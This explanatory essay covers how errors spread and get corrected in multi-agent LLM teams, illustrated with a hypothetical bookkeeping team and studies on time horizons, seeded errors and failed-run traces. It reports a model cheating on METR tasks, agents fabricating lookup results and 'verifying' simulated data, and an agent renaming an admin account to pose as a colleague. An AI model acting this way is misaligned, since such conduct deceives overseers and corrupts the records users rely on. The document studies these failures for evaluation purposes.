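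However, doubling the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

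Cheating can make the 50% horizon meaningless. Metavert reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A bookkeeping team could cheat similarly by posting an unexplained entry to make the ledger match the bank statement.

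The tasks also differ from office work. METR gives its agents self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In one of its newer tests, which requires judgment, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

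*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples are rough because the extrapolated horizons come from converting scores on a different index. But even if the gap were a third as large, an apparent two-hour horizon would shrink to about ten minutes.

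### Adding correction

In the models so far, any failure is final. In bookkeeping, agents can correct most errors, so the owner should also ask how much of the time the records are wrong.

Take one shared record, such as a supplier's payment terms, which the agents read and update repeatedly. At each step, a correct record becomes wrong with probability *a*, the introduction rate, and a wrong record becomes correct with probability *c*, the correction rate. If *E*ₜ is the chance that the record is wrong after *t* steps, then

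*E*ₜ₊₁ = *E*ₜ(1 − *c*) + (1 − *E*ₜ)*a*

Eventually errors appear as fast as the agents remove them, so *a*(1 − *E*) = *cE*. The long-run share of time with a live error is therefore

*E* = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

In the better team, *a* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.09, so the record is wrong 10% of the time and an error lasts 11 steps on average. The worse team has the same *a* but *c* = 0.01, so its record is wrong 50% of the time and an error lasts 100 steps on average. The next table shows how likely the record is to be wrong if it starts out correct.

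| Steps completed | *c* = 0.09 | *c* = 0.01 | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 43% | 63% |
| Long run | 10% | 50% | 100% |

The difference between the three teams is obvious after a hundred steps, but after ten, an evaluator would need a large sample to detect it. A short test mostly measures how often new errors appear, because errors have had little time to accumulate and agents have had little time to remove them.

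The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the better team also makes a rarer type of error, once in 1,000 steps, that none of its checks covers. These errors hardly affect the average correction rate, but after 1,000 steps there is a 63% chance that the record contains at least one, and it will stay there. An evaluator who plants errors to measure the two rates should therefore count each type separately.

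### Actions that nobody can undo

Correcting an error helps only if it happens before the error leads to an irreversible action. If the ledger shows a $4,000 debt to a supplier the firm owes nothing, and an agent emails the supplier to confirm the debt, fixing the ledger the next day does not withdraw the email.

Suppose that at every step a live error has a probability *d* of causing an action like this. The error then ends in one of two ways, and the chance that the action comes before the correction is

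*d* / (*c* + *d*)

With *d* = 0.01, one error in ten has an irreversible effect if *c* = 0.09, and half do if *c* = 0.01. If new errors appear at the same rate as before, the first irreversible mistake comes after 1,100 steps on average in the better team and after 300 in the worse one. Better correction postpones that mistake, but over a long enough period one becomes almost certain in either team. An irreversible mistake may already have happened even if the final ledger is entirely correct.

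Lowering *d* is often easier than raising *c*. The firm can hold outgoing emails for a day or require approval for any message that admits a debt. Removing a power makes *d* zero for the actions it allowed, as in the bookkeeping claim, which excludes releasing payments.

### When errors cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues found that a language model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the text it is working from contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. The introduction rate, treated so far as independent of earlier mistakes, can therefore rise as they accumulate. To measure execution alone, the researchers gave models both the knowledge and the plan that a long task required. The models still failed when simple tasks became longer, partly because of self-conditioning. Larger models showed the effect too. Letting a model reason before it answered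 reduced the effect and allowed it to carry out much longer tasks in one turn.

To add this feedback to the correction model, suppose each live error causes a new one with probability *b* per step. The average number of live errors settles at *a*/(*c* − *b*) if *b* is smaller than *c*. With *a* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.09, the average is 0.11 if errors cause no others, 0.25 if *b* = 0.05, and 1 if *b* = 0.08. Once *b* reaches 0.09, errors keep accumulating. A small change in how readily agents build on bad records can therefore greatly change the number of live errors when the team corrects errors only slightly faster than they spread.

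The strength of the effect in current models is less clear. Most now reason before they answer, which should weaken it. The rising hazard in Zhao's analysis, which covers models newer than those of 2025, is consistent with compounding errors, but the analysis does not isolate self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues studied a model's own errors, whereas an agent in an organization may also get a wrong figure from another agent or a shared table and accept it as correct. Starting a new conversation removes past errors from the agent's context but leaves the wrong figure in the table.

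### A million steps without an error

Long chains of steps can succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors (2025)* describes MAKER, a system that completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs. MAKER splits the task into single steps, asks a model for several answers to each, and accepts the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes.

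If each answer is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins the vote with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

When a model gets one step in ten wrong, requiring the chosen answer to lead by eight votes reduces the error rate to about one step in 43 million. The chance of completing a million steps without an error is then about 98%. A model that gets one step in a hundred wrong needs a lead of only four votes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the first model needs a lead of only one more vote for a job nine times as long.

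This works because each step of the puzzle can be judged separately. The current position of the disks and a fixed strategy determine the correct move, so a new agent doesn't need to know how the disks got there. The voting formula also holds only if the answers are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If a model gets a particular step wrong more often than right, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The bookkeeping team would have this problem if its instructions left out the rule for prepaid rent, since every copy of the coding agent would make the same mistake.

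*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents (2026)* develops a theory of when splitting and cross-checking keep errors from accumulating. The theory assumes that a check may fail to give an answer but never approves a false one. MAKER's votes don't guarantee this, so the paper treats MAKER as similar in structure to the theory but not an exact instance of it. The paper excludes ordinary debate between models, where messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". Most messages between the bookkeeping agents are closer to debate than to the checks the theory assumes.

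Some bookkeeping steps do resemble the puzzle. An agent can check whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total without knowing anything else about the firm. But it needs the March records to tell whether an invoice duplicates one from March, and to decide whether a repair should count as an expense or an asset, it needs to know a policy the firm may have settled a year ago. An agent that lacks the records or the policy may be wrong no matter how many times it votes.

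### What a fresh start hides

Four kinds of failure take time to develop, so a test that resets the records between tasks will tend to miss them. All four could occur in the bookkeeping team.

Records can go out of date over months of operation. For example, a supplier extends its payment terms from 30 days to 60, and the intake agent reads the notice but does not update the shared table, so the other agents keep scheduling payments for day 30. In a short test, the evaluator supplies a current table with each invoice, so the agents never have to maintain it.

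Commitments get lost in a similar way. In March, the team agrees by email with a supplier to deduct a $900 credit from the May invoice. By May, the software has cut that email from the agent's history to make room, and the agent drafts a payment for the full amount. The invoice, the purchase order and the payment all match, so an evaluator who looks only at May's documents would mark the work correct.

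A false belief can do more damage if the team writes it down. Suppose the coding agent wrongly concludes in January that a supplier's goods are exempt from sales tax and adds this to the team's notes. The agents then apply the exemption to every invoice from that supplier for a year, and the review agent finds no discrepancy because it consults the same notes. In short tests, the January mistake would count as one error, and the agent would start February with clean notes.

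Goals can also drift. Suppose the owner asks for accurate books and sets a limit of 50 referrals a month. After several months near the limit, most of the manager agent's messages are about referrals, and it begins to praise workers for avoiding them. The workers then start guessing in doubtful cases. A benchmark repeats the original goal at the start of every task, which removes the conditions for this drift.

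### When short-task scores are useful

A long task, in METR's sense, resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

An owner can apply the same test to the firm's work by imagining that the invoices arrive in random order and each goes to a new agent. If the correct answers would stay the same and a new agent could find them, short-task scores are a good guide to months of operation. Copying amounts and adding up totals pass this test. For such work, the evaluator can estimate the error rate from a large enough sample, and the length of the contract hardly matters. Short tests are also a quick way to reject a weak model or compare two models for the same narrow role.

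The correct answer when detecting duplicates, tracking credits or closing the books depends on what the team did earlier. For this work, a high score on separate tasks shows that errors will be infrequent at first, but not how long they will last or how far they will spread. Two teams could have the same score even if one team's books are wrong 10% of the time and the other's 50%. The owner can tell them apart only by following errors through each team's work.

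## Planting errors and tracking what the agents do with them

The easiest errors to follow are seeded errors, which are mistakes that an evaluator adds to the work on purpose, such as a wrong amount on an invoice. The evaluator then reads the trace, the full record of the agents' messages, actions and results, to see which agents repeated the mistake, which corrected it, and whether it reached the final books. An evaluator could follow natural errors the same way, but collecting them is slow. If 20 invoices in 1,000 go wrong, finding 200 errors means processing 10,000 invoices and checking every entry.

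### Setting up the test

The evaluator begins with a batch of past invoices, establishes the correct entry for each, and chooses the types of error to plant. They should include mistakes the firm has actually suffered, and some should be harder to spot than others. The agents must also have a fair chance of noticing each one, so some document they can open has to contradict it. For the bookkeeping team, the evaluator picks four types:

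- a changed line, so that the lines of the invoice no longer add up to its total
- a paid invoice that arrives again under a new number
- a currency changed from euros to dollars, although the purchase order is in euros
- a rent invoice whose period is now a month, although the lease shows that the amount covers a year

An error can enter through a source document, a message between agents, a shared table or a tool's output, and where it enters can matter a great deal. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors that a whole team received with errors that only one agent received. The teams used six layouts, from a simple chain to a mesh, and answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. When the planted error was in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the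 model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had the correct text. A mistake in the bookkeeping team's shared supplier table is therefore likely to do more damage than the same mistake in one email, and the evaluator should test both.

Each test needs two runs on the same invoices, starting from the same saved copy of the ledger: one with the planted error and a clean run without it. If the team gets an invoice wrong in both runs, the planted error was not the cause. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the evaluator should repeat the clean run a few times to learn how much the results differ by chance. The clean runs also show how often the agents spoil correct entries.

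For each agent, the evaluator then records whether the error was in its input and whether it was in its output. An agent may adopt the error, correct it, refer it to someone else, change it into a different error, or delete the item. Deletion should not count as correction, because a ledger with a missing invoice is also wrong. Software can compare amounts and dates, but a person or model has to judge free text and should not know which items contain planted errors.

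The whole test should run on a copy of the firm's systems with outgoing email switched off. A fake invoice left in the real ledger would make the firm's accounts wrong.

### Calculating the rates

Four rates describe what the agents did.

| Rate | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Errors in an agent's output, divided by errors in its input |
| Correction | Errors that a stage removes, divided by errors that reach it |
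| False correction | Correct entries that a check makes wrong, divided by correct entries it receives |
| Escape | Planted errors in the final books, divided by all planted errors |

Suppose the evaluator plants 200 errors in a batch of 1,000 invoices, 50 of each type. The intake agent rejects 60 of them and adopts the other 140, an adoption rate of 70%. The coding and reconciliation agents pass all 140 on. The review agent corrects 49 of these, or 35%, and the remaining 91 escape, so the escape rate is 91 out of 200, or 45.5%. Each stage's rate counts only the errors that reach it, so the escape rate is also the product of the shares that get through, 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455. With 200 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the escape rate runs from about 39% to 52%.

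The average hides large differences between the types.

| Planted error | Rejected at intake | Corrected in review | Escaped | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines don't match total | 38 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| Duplicate invoice | 14 | 20 | 16 | 32% |
| Wrong currency | 6 | 14 | 30 | 60% |
| Wrong rent period | 2 | 5 | 43 | 86% |
| All | 60 | 49 | 91 | 45.5% |

The team is good at arithmetic but poor at noticing when an invoice contradicts another document. The owner can, for instance, have software check the currency on every invoice against the purchase order.

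Catching errors is only half of what a check does. Suppose the clean runs show that the review agent also turns 3% of correct entries into wrong ones. If a share *p* of entries is wrong before any checking, *e* is the escape rate and *f* is the false-correction rate, the share that is wrong afterwards is

*pe* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Of 20 natural errors per 1,000 entries, about 9 survive the checks, assuming that natural errors enter at the same point as the planted ones and are as easy to catch. But the review agent also introduces errors into 3% of the 980 correct entries, or about 29. The checks therefore leave about 38 errors, nearly twice as many as before.

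The intake agent rejects 6 of the 20 errors and leaves 14. The review agent then corrects about 5 of those but adds 29, leaving about 38, so the firm's books would be more accurate without it. Because so few errors are left to find, review is worthwhile only if it introduces errors into less than 0.5% of correct entries.

An evaluator who looked only at the seeded batch's totals would have missed the problem. The batch had 200 errors before checking and 115 afterwards, including 91 that escaped and 24 that the review agent created among the 800 correct invoices. The apparent 42% reduction depended on one invoice in five being wrong, so an evaluator should always recalculate the result for the error rate the firm expects in practice.

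Stopping the review agent from editing may work better than dropping it. If it refers doubtful entries to the owner instead, it will refer about 34 a month, and the intake agent's 6 rejections bring the total to 40, within the limit of 50. Even if the owner decides every case correctly, about 9 errors will remain, more than the 5 the reliability claim allows.

The evaluator should give the same invoices to the single-agent baseline, which has no separate reviewer to catch its mistakes or introduce errors into its correct entries.

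### Measuring how long errors last

The four rates leave out time, and a correction can come too late to help. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts a standard engineering measure, the mean time to recovery, to groups of agents. It divides the delay into the time needed to detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out. It recommends reporting the median as well as the mean, because a few recoveries may take very long, for example when they wait for human approval.

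Or's formula measures recovery time from when the system detects the fault, so if an error sits unnoticed in the ledger for a month, that month isn't counted. In a seeded test, the evaluator knows when each error was planted and can measure from then instead.

The median recovery time must also count errors that the team never corrects. Suppose that, of 200 planted errors, the intake agent rejects 60 within an hour and the review agent corrects 49 five days later. The median is under an hour for the 109 errors that the team caught but five days for all 200, because the hundredth correction happens in review. If the team catches fewer than half of the errors, there is no median, and the evaluator should instead report the share that remained after a day, a week and a month. Recovery times measured in steps also give the per-step correction rate for the formula *a*/(*a* + *c*).

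### Predicting how an error will spread

Testing four types of error at each of five agents, with 50 copies of each combination, would take 1,000 planted errors. Yu and colleagues developed a three-step method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) that measures how individual agents respond to errors and then predicts how strongly an error will affect the final answer.

The first is to run matched pairs and compare the two versions of every agent's input and output. A language model scores how much each has changed, from 0 to 1, on four scales: factual error, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance to the task. These scores, which the researchers call discrepancies, measure how much the planted error changed the text, not whether the final answer is right.

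The second step is to fit two "response maps" for each agent, which are tables of weights estimated by regression. One map, *A*, describes how the planted error and the changes in earlier agents' outputs combine to change this agent's input. The other, *M*, describes how a change in the input alters the output. If **f** lists the changes coming from the source and the earlier agents, then

**x**_in = *A***f** and **x**_out = *M***x**_in

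Because *M* has a weight for every pair of scales, it can represent a factual error in the input that makes the output irrelevant as well as false.

The third step is to combine the maps in the order the agents work. The calculation starts from the measured change at the point of entry, predicts the first agent's output, uses that prediction to work out the next agent's input, and continues to the end. If agents send work back and forth, each round counts as a separate step.

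A version with one scale shows how this works. Suppose the intake agent passes on 80% of any change in its input, the coding agent 90% and the review agent 50%. The review agent's input depends 60% on the coding agent's entry and 40% on the intake agent's table. A planted change of size 1 then reaches the final output by two paths:

- through the coding agent: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.216
- directly from the intake agent's table: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.160

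The total is 0.376. Halving the review agent's response would reduce it to 0.188, while halving the coding agent's response would reduce it only to 0.268, because the direct path bypasses the coding agent. An owner with time to improve one agent should start with the review agent.

Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions, using three Qwen models. They compared REPA with a regression that predicts the final change directly from the planted one and ignores the agents in between. REPA was much better at predicting which combinations of error, entry point and layout would have the largest effects. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for the regression. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. A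 firm could use such a model to decide where to add a check, but not to estimate how many wrong invoices will reach its books.

The researchers also used a related calculation to find a broken agent. They disabled one agent, then looked for the agent whose work had deteriorated more than problems upstream could explain. This identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. In another test, disabling agents reduced the teams' accuracy from 32% to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 31%.

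As that last figure shows, these teams performed poorly even when nothing was wrong. They answered questions from supplied text and did not use tools or maintain records over time. Yu and colleagues fitted the maps separately for each layout, so the results don't show that measurements from one layout would apply to another. On a wider set of ten subjects, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

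Another weakness is that the model scoring the changes in the prediction experiment could see information about the planted error, though it was told to ignore it. If it didn't fully do so, its scores may have followed the experimenters' design more closely than the text, which could make the effects look more predictable than they were. The researchers later checked the scorer against two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and weaker agreement on hallucinations (0.60). That check used a different scoring procedure, and they acknowledge that it does not validate the earlier scores. In bookkeeping, an evaluator can avoid much of this problem by comparing amounts, dates and account codes directly.

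### Whether errors grow or shrink along a chain

Two studies of agents working in sequence seem to contradict each other. Singh and Pawar found in *The Hallucination Snowball* that errors become harder to catch as they pass from one agent to the next. They planted 346 false statements at the start of a chain of four agents that analyzed company finances. A false figure became part of a calculation, then a narrative, and finally an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth.

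When Singh and Pawar checked the work at every handover, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when they used the same tools only at the end. With no check, the survival rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than with the check at the end. They recommend putting the most effort into the first handover, where they estimate that 24.6% of errors escape, compared with 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about 11%, but Singh and Pawar report that 23.7% of the errors reached the final output undetected, so an evaluator should not treat the rates as successive filters like the bookkeeping team's 70% and 65%.

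*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors decreased along the chain of agents. The study used 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In chains of three, the average hallucination score, which measures how poorly a text's claims are supported, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

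Part of that fall may have come from a change of model rather than from correction. The average score for GPT-5.3 equals the average for first agents, and the average for Llama 3 equals that for third agents, so the main experiment evidently always used the models in the same order. A further experiment varied the order, which helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it went last, so working from earlier answers did help, but the improvement was a little over half the size of the one in the main experiment.

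Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while a single agent scored 0.792. To see what was happening, Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
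| The agent distorted or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in another way | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement in the hallucination score therefore came from saying less. Omissions may be acceptable in an essay about Rome, but a ledger has to contain every invoice.

The kind of work could explain why the two studies got different results. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents all rewrote the same answer, so each had a new chance to notice a false claim. In Singh and Pawar's chain, each agent turned the previous one's work into something new, which made the original figure harder to recognize. Bookkeeping is closer to Singh and Pawar's chain. A wrong currency is visible on an invoice but much harder to spot once the amount is part of a monthly total or a profit figure.

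### Counting repairs and harm

Other researchers have counted repairs and new mistakes without planting any errors. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) gave 673 multiple-choice questions to chains in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on it and a critic reviewed it. Every question had a known answer, so Barrak could record whether each agent repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 was useful as executor, with a repair rate of 10.01% and a harm rate of 0.25%, but its value as critic was doubtful, with a repair rate of 3.04% and a harm rate of 1.90%.

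The critic's net effect depends on what these percentages are shares of, which Barrak does not state. The procedure marks each question as repaired or harmed, which suggests that they are shares of all questions. If so, the critic raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. But if it repaired 3.04% of wrong answers and harmed 1.90% of correct ones, it would lower accuracy by about 1.4 points in a chain that was 90% accurate before review. An evaluator should always report the number of items behind each rate.

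Barrak concludes that most of the mistakes that survive begin with the planner. The method of assigning blame favors that conclusion because it counts every question that all three agents get wrong as the planner's mistake. Some of those questions may have been too hard for the executor and critic even without a wrong answer from the planner.

A smaller study shows why a check can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, let two small, older models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers to multiple-choice questions. On cybersecurity, Phi-3 first answered 60% correctly, then fixed 20 wrong answers and spoiled one right answer. On networking, Gemma-2 first answered 91% correctly, then spoiled slightly more answers than it fixed. An agent that is usually right has few errors to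 fix and many correct answers that it could spoil, like the bookkeeping team's reviewer.

### What the 17.2× figure means

The best-known numbers about error propagation come from Kim and colleagues, who compared single agents with four team layouts. They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams limit the amplification to 4.4 times. These figures are not multipliers for an error rate, so they do not imply that an independent team would turn a 2% error rate into 34%.

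Kim and colleagues define two factors. The task-level factor divides the share of tasks that a team fails by the share that a single agent fails. The trace-level factor measures the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens, or pieces of text, in the records of the runs. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. They refer readers to their section on error dynamics for the estimate, but that section gives only the results and their confidence intervals, not a formula, so another team couldn't calculate the same factor for its own agents from the description.

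They put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply even lower factors, from 0.98 to 1.18. The table shows these ratios next to the trace-level factors. It also shows the rates of two kinds of error that matter in bookkeeping: numerical drift, which means a figure is more than 5% off, and coordination failures, which include misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments.

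| Layout | Success rate | Task-level ratio | Trace-level factor | Numerical drift | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20.9–24.1% | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 23.2% | 0% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 26.4% | 12.4% |

People understandably misread the larger figures, because Kim and colleagues themselves described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, in a Google Research blog post about an earlier version of the study. The paper's statistical model gives little reason to treat error amplification as a cause of failure. Once the model controls for efficiency and other measures of coordination, error amplification has no significant effect of its own on performance. It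 matters only in combination with how well a single agent does.

The layouts seem to differ in the errors they produce. Independent teams, which never compare their work, did worst overall. Centralized teams had fewer numerical errors than single agents, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the orchestrator checking the workers' results. Hybrid teams had the most numerical errors and by far the most coordination failures. The bookkeeping team has a hybrid layout, so its evaluator should plant some errors in the messages that workers send each other, and repeat the test with messaging between workers switched off.

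Kim and colleagues planted no errors, and none of these figures separates the errors a team made from the errors it caught.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, although the calculation for the bookkeeping team assumed they were equally easy. To plant factual errors, Yu and colleagues had a model change one concrete detail, such as a date or a quantity, and leave the rest of the text alone. An edit like that can create a contradiction that a careful reader could spot. An agent that misreads a lease will often write a note justifying the wrong figure and carry it into other records, so that everything is consistent. A reviewer that runs on the same model may also misread the lease in the same way. On the other hand, an evaluator may plant subtler mistakes than the team would normally make.

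Jamshidi and colleagues included planted errors in their study design but report no separate results for them, so readers can't compare planted errors with natural ones. Until somebody makes that comparison on similar work, an owner should treat the escape rate for planted errors as an estimate that may well be too low.

The mix of error types is easier to correct for. The bookkeeping test used equal numbers of four types, but suppose 60% of the firm's natural errors concern periods, 20% currencies, 15% duplicates and 5% totals. Weighting each type's escape rate by its share gives an overall rate of 69% instead of 45.5%. About 14 of the 20 natural errors would then get past the checks, instead of 9.

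Software testers have long used a related calculation to estimate how many natural errors remain. If the team catches 54.5% of the planted errors and also catches 11 natural ones, there were probably about 20 natural errors, and the team missed 9. But if it catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones, there were about 40, and it missed 29. The estimate is therefore accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the natural ones.

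Planted errors resemble natural ones more closely when the evaluator reuses the team's own mistakes. Whenever somebody finds a natural error, the evaluator saves the wrong entry with the notes and messages that supported it, and later puts them all into a test. A review agent that finds a mistake in every fifth invoice may become more suspicious than it would be in an ordinary month, so some batches should contain only about 2% errors. If the team catches a smaller share of the errors in those batches, the evaluator should use the lower figure.

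Planted errors may be the only practical source of evidence about rare and serious failures. A firm that receives one fraudulent invoice in 1,000 would need years to see how its team handles 300 of them, but an evaluator can plant 300 in a test. If the team accepts none, its true acceptance rate for fraudulent invoices is below 1% with 95% confidence, so fewer than one in 100,000 of all invoices should be a fraud that the team accepts. That would be well within the firm's limit for serious failures, provided the planted invoices are as convincing as a real fraudster's.

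## Finding out whether agents catch one another's mistakes

Seeding errors shows how many known mistakes a team catches, but little about why agents overlook mistakes they make themselves. To learn why, the evaluator has to read the traces of runs that went wrong without seeded errors. The evaluator can then test whether two agents that check the same work miss the same errors, since a second reviewer that misses exactly what the first missed catches no additional errors.

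### Reading the trace of a failed run

In a natural failure, nobody knows in advance where the error began, so the evaluator must work backward from the wrong result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a written procedure for doing this and illustrates it with a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

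| What to find | Question | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | What is the earliest wrong step that led to the failure? | The agent decided to rename an account instead of searching the directory |
| Spread | Which later messages, records and actions relied on it? | The question went to the wrong person, and the agent kept believing that Alex had received it |
| Contrary evidence | Did the trace contain anything that contradicted the error? | Yes, in two observations |
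| Detection | Who noticed that something was wrong? | Nobody |
| Response | What did the agents do, and did it remove the error? | Nothing, and the account kept its false name |
| Symptom | When did the failure become visible? | During the 81 turns of waiting |

The evaluator should also record what happened to any contrary evidence. An agent may have used it, acknowledged it but continued as before, received it without mentioning it, or never received it. These cases need different fixes. If the bookkeeping team records a year's rent as one month's because no agent opened the lease, the owner can have the software attach the lease to the invoice. That won't help if the review agent already had the lease and approved the entry anyway.

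The evaluation should also record whether a response corrected the source of the error, not only whether the team responded. Suppose the manager agent notices a wrong tax amount and tells the coding agent to redo the entry. The coding agent corrects the entry but leaves the false exemption that caused the mistake in the team's notes, so the next invoice from that supplier goes wrong in the same way.

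### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues took 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections and applied the procedure to them. Most runs were attempts to answer research questions. Twenty-nine runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Another 59 came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles.

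In these 88 runs, the median origin came 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the origins were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a lookup that the agent never performed. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its group a garbled or altered task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question.

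In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 41 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. For example, a verifier remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents therefore failed to act on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%), and acted on it in only seven.

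An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The flag usually came from the agent that had made the error or from its orchestrator, and came from another agent in only 3 runs. Some runs also contained a vaguer expression of doubt, such as a request to "please verify", that nobody followed up. The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, mostly by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that its team was stuck in a loop and chose a different next action, but it kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

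These figures make the agents look worse than they should because the study includes only failed runs. Wang and colleagues also define the main error in each run as one whose consequences carried through to the failure, which almost rules out errors that the agents fully corrected. An evaluator who examined only the 91 planted errors that the bookkeeping team missed would likewise find a correction rate of zero, although the team caught 109 of 200. Some of the 95 runs contained other errors that the agents repaired. The study therefore describes how uncorrected errors survive, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents correct one another.

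It is more useful as a guide to repairs. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the agents would have repeated the error after being restored, because the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule. These judgments come from reading the traces, and nobody has rerun the agents with the repairs in place.

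### Crashes, annotators and labels

Some failures have little to do with the agents' reasoning. In 26 (45%) of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the original collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. An evaluator should therefore search the logs for crashes, timeouts and refused requests before reading anything else, and count those runs separately. Such a failure would still hurt the bookkeeping firm, but a better review agent would not prevent it.

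The count of crashes comes from a text search of all 184 runs, so it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Most of the study's other results depend on annotations by a language model, Claude, with a separate instance reading each trace. Wang and colleagues report no agreement figures between human annotators. They compared the step where Claude placed the origin of the error with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive in the same 88 runs, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two matched exactly in 40 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs, which is reasonable because the error may have entered before the decisive step. It was later in 11, usually because the agents had repaired the error that people marked and a different one caused the failure. The comparison supports the finding that errors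 enter early, but it does not test the claims about contrary evidence and responses, for which there were no human labels.

People do not always agree on where a failure began either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators independently looked for the earliest point at which somebody could have acted on a failure. All three chose the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. Using several models instead of people does not remove the disagreement. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models given the same final response and correct answer could disagree about why a run had failed. For the bookkeeping team, two people could read the same 30 traces before a model annotates the rest. If the model disagrees with them much more than they disagree with each other, its percentages are of little use.

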